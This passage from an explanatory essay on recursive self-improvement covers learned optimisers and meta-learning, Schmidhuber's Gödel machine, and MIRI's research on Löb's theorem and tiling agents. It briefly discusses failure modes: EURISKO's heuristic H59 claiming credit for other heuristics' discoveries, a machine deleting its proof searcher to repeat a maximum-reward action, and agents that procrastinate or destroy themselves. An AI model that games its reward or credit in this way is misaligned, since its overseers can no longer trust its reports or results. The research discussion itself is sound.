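The argument against counting this work as RSI is that the procedure making the improvements is not itself improved. AutoML-Zero may find a much better learning algorithm, but it searches for the next one exactly as it searched for the first. Likewise, the sorting program's searches took ten hours no matter how fast it had become at sorting.

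Schmidhuber replies that true metalearning is narrower than most of what is called metalearning. It requires a learning algorithm that can rewrite its own code, inside a framework that keeps only useful changes. That framework, the success-story algorithm, is fixed too, but it only accepts or undoes changes and never proposes them. This makes it an evaluator, and RSI does not require the evaluator to improve. If any fixed part disqualified a system, EURISKO would fail as well, because Lenat had to protect some of its code.

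It therefore matters whether the fixed part of a system makes the changes or only judges them. Gradient descent makes the changes in Irie and colleagues' network, so that network falls outside RSI proper. The fixed part only judges changes in the success-story learner, Kirsch and Schmidhuber's pool and Metz and colleagues' optimisers, so these have the right structure for RSI. Kirsch and Schmidhuber, however, leave open whether the rule that decides which of their networks run is itself a minimal optimiser. Yampolskiy classes meta-learning as ordinary self-improvement, which is right for AutoML-Zero but does not fit these three systems.

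Having the right structure doesn't show that each improver was better than the last, and none of the three projects ran a swap test to find out.

### Where the research stands in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent success is in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that discovers the rule by which agents learn. Many agents play games under the current rule, and an outer loop adjusts the rule so that they learn better. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the discovered rule can match or beat human-designed ones on three sets of games. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

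Discovering an early version of the rule took about 34 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure on a much smaller scale and uses the Adam optimizer to update the rule. The discovered rule trains game-playing agents but is not used to discover its successor.

Other groups have used language models to propose the rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the models write the variations that AutoML-Zero made at random, while the network architecture, optimiser and training loop stay fixed. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to code in general. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues report that meta-learning is growing in popularity but that its methods had rarely been compared.

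Learned optimisers now take far less computation to train. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that training an earlier one, VeLO, took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips, roughly ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. They trained their own optimiser on four tiny image-recognition tasks in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. It was then competitive with AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task a million times larger than those it had learned from. People still have to choose the step size, which Moudgil and colleagues deliberately excluded because learning it had made an earlier version generalise badly.

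Hand-designed optimisers remain the usual choice in practice, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues acknowledge in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). Their improved version of Celo2 beat Muon, a strong recent hand-designed optimiser, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but lost to it at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) argues for learned optimisers on the basis of compute time instead. On one vision test, AdamW was the best of the hand-designed optimisers, but tuning it took 7.52 GPU-hours, while training the paper's learned optimiser from scratch took 0.87.

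The link to RSI has become explicit again. Kirsch (2026) gave the first invited talk at a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2026. Yet Huang and colleagues train their learned optimisers with AdamW, and early in training the learned optimisers imitate a hand-designed one. The team has little reason to use learned optimisers for the outer training, as Metz and colleagues did, because it takes less than seven GPU-hours and a better outer optimiser could save only part of that.

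## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after proof

The success-story learner changed itself first and found out later whether the change had helped. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built formulas that refer to themselves.

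The fifth version of the paper, from December 2006, proves that every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal" if the machine's axioms are true. It reports no experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything, and the search for a first proof could easily take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

### The parts of the machine

Any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine once it loads the right software, as Schmidhuber explains in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*. It still can't compute anything that other computers can't. The machine has a single life, divided into cycles, and starts with three pieces of software:

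- The initial policy deals with the outside world. It reads inputs, chooses outputs and collects rewards. Any existing learning algorithm will do.
- The proof searcher runs alongside the policy and looks for proofs about the machine's own future.
- The axioms are the statements that a proof may take for granted.

There are six kinds of axiom:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless a jump is due, the pointer to the next instruction rises by one each cycle |
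| Rewards and costs | Whenever the input in bits 17 and 18 is 11, total reward rises by 3 |
| Environment | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty and text | The usual rules of probability, arithmetic and string handling |
| Initial state, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 of memory were 010 at the start |
| Goal | The utility function |

A variable called *switchprog* holds a proposed rewrite, which is a program that edits the machine's software when it runs. Another variable, *switchbit*, starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the machine commits to the rewrite.

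The searcher builds proofs by running small programs called proof techniques, which use six special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, and a third deletes a theorem to free memory. None of these can add an invalid step, so checking a finished proof is trivial. A fourth copies a candidate rewrite into *switchprog*.

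The fifth instruction turns an observation into a theorem. If bits 6 to 9 of memory contain 1001 at cycle 7,775,555, the machine may add that to the proof as an established fact. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find its output. The instruction first has to check that the bits won't change while it reads them.

The last instruction, *check()*, can end the search. It tests whether the latest theorem is the one required and whether there is still time to act on it. If so, it sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until the time given in the theorem, and transfers control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything except a few areas reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

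### What the machine has to prove

The machine's goal is to maximise the reward still to come. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E_μ [ Σ *r*(τ) | *s*, *Env* ], where τ runs from *time* to *T*.

Here *s* is the machine's state, meaning everything in its memory, and *Env* is the state of the environment. The current cycle is *time*, the last cycle of the machine's life is *T*, and *r*(τ) is the reward in cycle τ, which Σ adds up over the cycles. The environment is governed by a probability distribution, μ. The axioms may not specify μ, only a set of distributions that includes it. E_μ is the expected value under μ, and the vertical bar means "given". So *u* is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life, given the current states of the machine and its environment.

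This function accounts for the time spent thinking, because the machine could have used the cycles it spends on searching for proofs or installing a rewrite to gain reward. The designer can choose a different goal, such as getting the best result in the worst case, as long as it has a formal definition.

The theorem that triggers a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, has this form:

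*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The symbol ⊕ means "with this one bit set as shown". On the left, *switchbit* is 1 and the machine runs *switchprog*, while on the right it is 0 and the machine keeps running its current software. The formula means that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

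The right-hand side, "continuing to search", includes every other rewrite that the proof searcher would later find and install, because the searcher is part of the current software. A rewrite therefore has to do more than beat the present program as it stands.

Many kinds of change could in principle pass this test. The machine might alter how it divides its time between the policy and the searcher, or run experiments to learn about its environment. If it were going to run for 100 years, it might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware.

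### How a program can describe itself

The axioms describe the software and are also part of it. This self-reference is possible because a program can contain a compact description of itself, together with instructions for expanding the description. It can't contain a literal copy of itself, because part of a finite string is always shorter than the whole, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

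The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. An English version would be:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself, because the same words appear in it twice, once as a command and once as the text the command acts on.

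Zhang and colleagues trace the trick to a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation turns each program into one that prints the original's text, the theorem gives a quine, which is a program that prints its own text.

A Gödel machine uses the same trick for its axioms. Listing an axiom for every few bits of memory would take far more room than the bits themselves, so the machine stores a rule that reconstructs its initial memory and produces the axiom for any part of it when needed.

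### An example with a million cycles left

Suppose a machine has one million cycles left and earns one unit of reward for every ten cycles it runs, including cycles spent on proof search. If it never changes, it will earn another 100,000 units. The searcher finds a rewrite that saves 10% of all future steps, including the searcher's own, but takes 1,000 cycles to install. The machine would then have 999,000 cycles left and need only nine for each unit, so it would earn 111,000.

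That easily beats never changing, but the machine must also compare switching now with waiting. Suppose the unchanged machine would eventually find a better rewrite, which also takes 1,000 cycles to install and reduces the cycles needed per unit to eight. Switching now would speed up the search for it. The table gives the total reward for waiting, with nothing else installed in the meantime, and for two versions of the rewrite available now.

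| When the unchanged machine would find the better rewrite | Wait for it | Switch now, keep searching | Switch now, delete the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 cycles | 124,750 | 124,688 | 111,000 |
| After 100,000 cycles | 122,375 | 123,500 | 111,000 |
| After 600,000 cycles | 109,875 | 117,250 | 111,000 |
| Never | 100,000 | 111,000 | 111,000 |

Switching now takes 1,000 cycles and shortens the wait for the better rewrite by a tenth, so it saves time if that rewrite is more than 10,000 cycles away. If it is only 5,000 cycles away, skipping the smaller rewrite is slightly better. The target theorem is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

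Deleting the searcher beats waiting only if the better rewrite is more than 555,000 cycles away. Even then, deletion may fail the test, because continuing to search is worth more than 111,000 if the unchanged machine would soon find the version that keeps the searcher.

The example also shows why target theorems can be hard to prove. The machine would have to rule out finding a better rewrite within the next 10,000 cycles, and it may have no way to do so except to run the search for that long. Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof involves a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to install. The installation time matters because if it were one cycle in the example above, switching would be worthwhile unless the better rewrite were ten cycles away or less.

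### Optimal compared with what?

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes a formally defined utility function and consistent axioms. Under those conditions, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof is a single paragraph because the machine must already have proved this comparison, as part of the target theorem, before it rewrites itself, and it could not have done so if waiting were better.

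The first rewrite to pass is therefore the best choice relative to the machine's goal, axioms, remaining time and memory, and original searcher. It is compared only with what that searcher would have found, so a machine with a poor searcher still makes "globally optimal" rewrites, even though far better programs may exist.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose installation takes 1,000 cycles according to the axioms but 200,000 in reality. The machine could validly prove that the rewrite earns 111,000, install it, and end up with about 89,000.

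In the paper's list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem already covers the risk that a useful first rewrite leads to a disastrous second one. The left-hand side adds up rewards for the rest of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of any later rewrites by the new software. Every change has to pass the same test, so the machine doesn't need the separate levels of the 1987 thesis, one for improving its searcher and another for improving how it improves its searcher. It is harder to say whether a machine can prove such things about a successor that acts on its own proofs, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

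Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not cheat by installing a utility function that gives enormous rewards for nothing, because it judges the change by its present utility function, under which those rewards have no value. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) applies the same rule to axioms, which the machine may replace only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful.

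Lenat had to move some of EURISKO's code out of the program's reach after the heuristic H59 began getting credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A Gödel machine has no protected code. Zhang and colleagues stress that it can rewrite even the text of its axioms, so its only safeguard is the proof requirement. That requirement would block a rewrite like H59, but it wouldn't correct a badly chosen goal. Schmidhuber accepts that if repeating one simple action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and keep repeating the action.

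### The price of the first proof

The machine's initial searcher tries proof techniques in phases. Every technique has a starting probability, which is higher for shorter ones. If the techniques are strings of bits, one that is *n* bits long has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, giving each one 2ⁱ steps multiplied by its probability. In phase 30, for example, a 20-bit technique gets 1,024 steps and a 30-bit technique gets one. The searcher then undoes whatever the techniques wrote and starts the next phase, in which each of them gets twice as many steps.

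A technique of *n* bits that needs *t* steps to produce its proof finishes only in a phase with a budget of about 2ⁿ × *t* steps, so finding it takes about 2ⁿ times as long as running it.

Consider a technique that needs only a millionth of a second to produce its proof:

- If it is 20 bits long, the factor is about one million and the search takes about a second.
- If it is 100 bits long, the factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The search takes about 40 million billion years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe.

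A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text. In a programming language with 64 equally likely instructions, it is 17 instructions.

Schmidhuber describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity, which is accurate in the technical sense of the phrase. Computer scientists often compare algorithms by how their running time grows as problems get harder, ignoring any constant multiplier. For a given technique, 2ⁿ is a constant, so this comparison ignores it, however large it is.

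The search improves on going through all proofs in order of length, because a short technique can generate a very long proof. Once the machine has proved one target theorem, it can spend half its time on techniques that build on the successful one. It might also rewrite the searcher and remove much of the multiplier. But it has to find its first proof with the original searcher, so the full multiplier applies at least once.

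The search is faster when useful techniques have short encodings. Schmidhuber closes his paper by asking which theorems people should supply as extra axioms, so that the machine needn't prove them from scratch. Experience can also shorten the encodings. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on Ray Solomonoff's observation in the 1980s that a system can encode a solution more briefly by reusing parts of earlier ones. Each bit saved halves the search time, so shortening a technique from 100 bits to 20 makes it about 10²⁴ times faster to find. Achille and Soatto argue that learning which programs are likely to be useful was impractical until recently, but that large language models can now do it. Search time was a stronger objection in 2006 than it is today.

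### Levin's search and Hutter's AIXI

The proof search adapts one that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of *n* bits a 2⁻ⁿ share of the time, until one of them produces a correct answer. This works only when answers are quick to check, and the only direct way to check a plan for the machine's whole life is to carry it out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, does cover lifelong learning. It predicts using a weighted mixture of possible environments and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, but it generally needs unlimited computation. A bounded version first examines every proof up to a chosen length *L*, which takes time proportional to *L* × 2ᴸ.

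*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a method even closer to the Gödel machine. The method looks for proofs that some program solves the given problem within a known time, and runs the program with the best proven limit. Apart from some overheads, it takes at most five times the proven limit of any such program. The largest overhead is a constant amount of time, exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber objects that the search procedure in all these methods can never change, so they never lose their constant overheads, which typically far exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could remove its own. This advantage is why it belongs in a history of recursive self-improvement, though until its first rewrite it has much the same problem as the others.

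### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may be target theorems. A Gödel machine would have to ignore an excellent rewrite, even with unlimited time, if its axioms were too weak to prove the benefit. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments in which the machine could never prove any target theorem.

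Zhang and colleagues use a theorem by the logician Henry Rice to show a related result, that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it reaches a given level of performance. Schmidhuber replies that such objections concern infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life and only has to prove particular cases. Suppose the machine's policy begins with a long, unrewarding set-up phase, but pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof may then show that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many valuable rewrites have proofs. Schmidhuber says that people usually don't know in advance whether a provable improvement exists.

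The environment axioms are a bigger problem. One frequently asked question is whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber answers that the machine only needs the standard axioms of probability. Researchers routinely prove theorems about learning in random environments. Another question is what happens if the environment isn't computable. Schmidhuber points out that physicists write finite, computable theories about real numbers, most of which no computer can calculate, so a proof may still be possible.

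Both answers are correct, but neither explains where the axioms come from. A Gödel machine that wrote software for people would need formal statements about what its users will ask for and how they will react. Very few rewrites would be provably better if those statements allowed for almost anything, and more specific statements could easily be wrong. Hutter concedes that his own method is no help with poorly specified problems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is getting a formal model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems. They see no conflict between proof and randomness as such.

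Even when a proof exists, the machine may not find it in time. Asked whether automated theorem proving was too hard, Schmidhuber replied that important mathematical results, such as the four-colour theorem, already depended heavily on computer search. Small changes may also be much easier to justify than complete rewrites. If the fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour, a machine might quickly prove that it should set out now and choose a route later. For such cases, Schmidhuber suggests a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that requires only that a change do no harm.

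Some readers cited the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method can be better than all others across every possible problem. Schmidhuber answered that these results apply only when all the problems in a finite set are equally likely.

Schmidhuber's weakest reply is that people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. People often adopt changes without proof because tests suggest that the changes work. Lenat kept heuristics on that basis, and Metz and colleagues' system copied the optimisers that had done better on its training tasks. Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm also relies on measured rewards, which he counts as a drawback in the 2006 paper. A machine that requires proof avoids mistakes caused by misleading tests, but it also misses every improvement that only tests can support.

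Wu and colleagues still require each change to be justified, but they accept statistical evidence instead of proof. Before testing begins, the user sets a limit, say 5%, on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Each test gets a share of that limit. Under one of their schemes, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. The guarantee depends on using fresh test data for each candidate and keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach.

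Wu and colleagues also simulated accepting changes after a quick check on eight pairs of results. At one of the two accuracy levels they tested, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. Their own rule lets a system install changes that nobody could prove useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, also relies on tests instead of proof.

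Wu and colleagues drop the comparison with everything the searcher might find later. In the earlier example, their test could approve the 10% rewrite even if the better one were only 5,000 cycles away. That mistake would lose about 62 of almost 125,000 units of reward.

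## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

A Gödel machine installs a rewrite only after proving that it will help. If the rewritten machine will also act on its own proofs, the original machine needs assurance that the conclusions of those proofs will be true. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, shows that a consistent machine cannot prove this in general about a successor with the same axioms. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the problem from about 2013. They found several partial solutions, all with drawbacks.

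### Approving decisions in advance

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor with the same essential properties, which then builds another, like identical tiles covering a floor. The glossary entry *tiling agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

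The agent can't decide whether to trust a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do, because then the agent would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. Vingean reflection means reasoning reliably about a smarter successor in abstract terms. In the usual model, a rational agent maximises expected utility and has to work out its later choices before it can value its present ones, so it can't reason this way.

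MIRI therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, which can cover all of a program's future behaviour without listing it. Fallenstein and Soares thought that real agents were unlikely to act on proofs alone, but they knew of no better formal model.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a simple agent of this kind. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a suggester that is not fully trusted. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

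Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The obvious argument for accepting is:

1. The new fallback is at least as good as the old one.
2. The successor will either use the new fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as the old fallback.

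The agent can establish step 2 by inspecting the successor's code, and step 1 may also be easy. The difficulty is step 3.

### What Löb's theorem forbids

Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic and for statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is that *T* proves a statement *P* whenever *T* proves "if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P*".

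The sentence in quotation marks looks harmless, since it only says that *T* is right about *P*. But *T* can prove it only for statements that *T* can prove anyway. One way to see why uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P*".
2. Add the assumption that *P* is false, and call the enlarged system *T*\*. It follows that *T*\* proves "*P* is not provable in *T*".
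3. *T*\* contains a contradiction exactly when *T* proves *P*, because assuming the opposite of *P* and reaching a contradiction is a proof of *P*. So *T*\* has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *T*\* must be inconsistent.
5. By step 3, *T* proves *P*.

If *T* could prove in general that whatever it proves is true, it would prove the quoted sentence for every *P*, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove this about itself.

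The original agent can still check a particular proof from its successor line by line and accept the conclusion. The problem arises only when it has to approve all of the successor's proofs in advance, as it must to build a smarter successor.

Fallenstein and Soares show that if the agent had an axiom that its own proofs are reliable, it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available. An agent with the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't complete step 3, so it can't use this argument to approve even a successor that differs from it only by a small, obviously safe change.

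### Weaker axioms for every successor

However, an agent can endorse a system weaker than its own. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and define *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on in the same way. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, which can approve one using *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument.

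The loss of strength is unavoidable if each agent endorses its successor completely. An agent that knows its successor's theorems are true can prove all of them itself, and can also prove that the successor's axioms are consistent, which the successor can't do.

Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory, though the limit of seven is only an example. A designer could start at *T* with a subscript of one trillion, and the agent might never run out of levels in practice. Such a large number is still a problem because of a different paradox.

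### The button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice on the next turn. If it trusts its future self completely, it can reason that on the next turn it will either press the button or have proved that waiting is still fine. Either way the button gets pressed eventually, so it can wait. It reasons the same way on every later turn and never presses the button.

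Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox. In the example, an agent limited to ZFC does press the button, because it can't prove that its future self will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle has to let an agent trust a good successor enough to approve it, but not so much that each version leaves the work to the next.

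The descending sequence of systems does limit procrastination. An agent starting with *T*₇ could put off pressing the button for at most seven turns, though one starting with a trillion levels could wait a trillion turns.

Replacing proof with probability isn't enough to avoid the paradox. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein showed that it could procrastinate in almost the same way.

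### Waterfalls and moving limits

Herreshoff's proposal, known as Marcello's waterfall, was an endless sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next. The systems keep getting weaker but never run out, just as the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... shrink without reaching zero. This permits any number of rewrites, but according to the workshop report *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, it is subject to the procrastination paradox.

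Fallenstein found a sequence of systems in which every system proves only true statements and each one proves that the next is consistent. Consistency guarantees that whatever a system proves is true for one important class of claims, those that a calculation could disprove if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is an example, in an environment that a computer could simulate. If the claim were false, simulating events up to the time the AI destroys the world would disprove it. A system that proved the false claim could also prove the counterexample, which would make it inconsistent.

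No amount of waiting can refute the claim that someone eventually presses the button, so the agent's limited trust doesn't cover that claim and can't be used to justify endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to ordinary rewards by discounting later ones, so that rewards after some point can change the total only slightly.

Model polymorphism, also called parametric polymorphism, lets successors keep the agent's axioms. The axioms contain a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. If the system proves something about κ, and κ is greater than zero, the agent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because what the agent accepts is slightly weaker than what its successor proved. The agent's goals have to allow for this difference, for instance by being about the next κ steps.

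| Proposal | How many rewrites? | Endless procrastination? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending ladder | A fixed number | No | The agent eventually runs out of levels |
| Marcello's waterfall | Unlimited | Yes | Each agent can leave the work to the next |
| Consistency waterfall | Unlimited | No | Trust covers only some kinds of claim |
| Model polymorphism | Unlimited | No | Trust covers only some of the agent's goals |

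The last two proposals solve both of the original problems, yet the workshop participants were still dissatisfied. They came up with harder tests:

- **Imitation.** An agent faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it still can't save time by doing the same thing. Model polymorphism lets it trust the copy's future decisions but not the present one.
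- **The notebook.** An agent proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It knows that it must have proved the theorem, but can't conclude that the theorem is true without proving it again.
- **Self-destruction.** An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will stay safe. A waterfall agent can replace itself with a slightly weaker version instead, but it would want to do this every time it examined its own code.

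The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "I have proved *P*" as if it were *P*, without adding *P* to its beliefs. The agent would treat "I have proved that I have proved *P*" the same way, and so on. This deals with the notebook, but not with imitation or the original obstacle.

Ordinary software can rely on its saved files without this difficulty because a programmer decided that it should, but MIRI wanted an agent that could justify the decision itself.

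### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a different kind of self-trust in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises these probabilities as a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs.

The probabilities act as prices. If a statement has a probability of 0.7, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A predictable error would let some trader make money indefinitely, so such errors have to disappear over time.

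This produces a weaker but useful form of trust. Once the algorithm has run long enough, if it learns that more computation will lead it to give a claim a probability of at least 90%, it gives the claim a probability of roughly 90% or more right away. It also becomes confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, though it can't prove that they never will. Löb's theorem doesn't block either result, because the algorithm only has to expect its later beliefs to be well calibrated, not prove that they are true.

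The guarantees hold in the limit, with no useful bound on how long they take to apply, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The trust also holds only between earlier and later stages of one fixed algorithm. To approve a successor with a new design, an agent would have to judge the successor's decisions as well as its beliefs. Researchers were still trying to make agents based on logical induction tile in 2018.

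*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, and twelve years passed before Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

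### Does the obstacle stop a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that it does. In their terms, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Another version of their paper gives an example in which a machine, G1, will by default become G2, which has the same proof searcher. G1 could instead become G2′, which has a very slightly modified searcher. To justify the change, G1 has to prove that G2′ will earn at least as much as G2. The natural argument is that G2′ will make only rewrites that it has proved useful, but this helps only if G1 can show that what G2′ proves is true.

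The comparison with G2 is also difficult because G1 can't prove that G2's axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, G2 can prove anything, and it might happen to prove that it should adopt the best possible policy and then adopt it. G1 therefore can't show that any change is strictly better than leaving things alone, which is what Schmidhuber's target theorem requires.

Schmidhuber could reply that G1 doesn't need to establish whether the theorems are true. If the new searcher uses the same axioms and rules as the old one, G1 may be able to prove that it finds exactly the same theorems, only faster, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that two programs are equivalent.

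This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the machine has to prove that its reward will increase. Finding the next rewrite sooner is an advantage only if that rewrite is beneficial. If the axioms are wrong and the rewrite is harmful, a faster searcher causes harm earlier. G1 therefore still needs a reason to trust the proofs, unless it can work out what the searcher will find.

Schmidhuber could also point out, as he does about other limits on proof, that a real machine has a finite life, so it needs to trust only proofs short enough to find in the time it has left. For any fixed length, it could in principle check every possible proof and confirm that none ends in a contradiction. Löb's theorem allows this, but checking them all would take far longer than the search the machine was trying to speed up.

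The Löbian obstacle mainly affects rewrites that leave a proof searcher in place, which are the ones that would make self-improvement recursive. A machine that deletes its searcher and keeps pressing Schmidhuber's maximum-reward lever has no later proofs to trust, but it also stops improving itself.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only the rewrites that a machine does make. Fallenstein and Soares show that the natural proof fails, but they do not rule out another proof for a particular rewrite. Still, anyone who wants to build a Gödel machine has to explain how it would approve a better version of its own searcher, and proving that the new searcher is equivalent to the old one would cover only some cases.

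### What the work was for

The motive was safety. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues for caution in building systems that could exceed human intelligence, and the goal in the 2015 report was for an initial agent to reason reliably about its future versions. According to a document on MIRI's research published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the aim was to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for systems that change. Building practical AI out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal".

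The formal model reflects that aim. It takes the suggester as given and doesn't cover how to find good changes, which is the improver's main job. MIRI was therefore studying how to make recursive self-improvement trustworthy much more than how to build it. The two problems overlap for a machine that acts only on proofs, because it can't improve its searcher until it has some way to trust the result. Systems that accept changes based on tests avoid this obstacle but lack the guarantee a proof would provide.

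In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs, using strong extra axioms. Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* describe a possible use for such research in software that installs a new version of itself only after analysing it. Kumar had moved to DeepMind by the time of *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview on the same subject.

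At MIRI, the problem became part of a broader study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties such agents face, including having to reason about themselves with models smaller than the world they describe. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Abram Demski left that August and looked for funding to continue. *Understanding Trust* came out seven months later.

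Better verification tools and language models have since revived the idea of self-modification with proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposed requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification. A designer can avoid the Löbian obstacle here by having a separate program, which the system can't alter, check the proofs. People then have to trust that checker, but the system never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

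## AERA and the attempt to implement a Gödel machine

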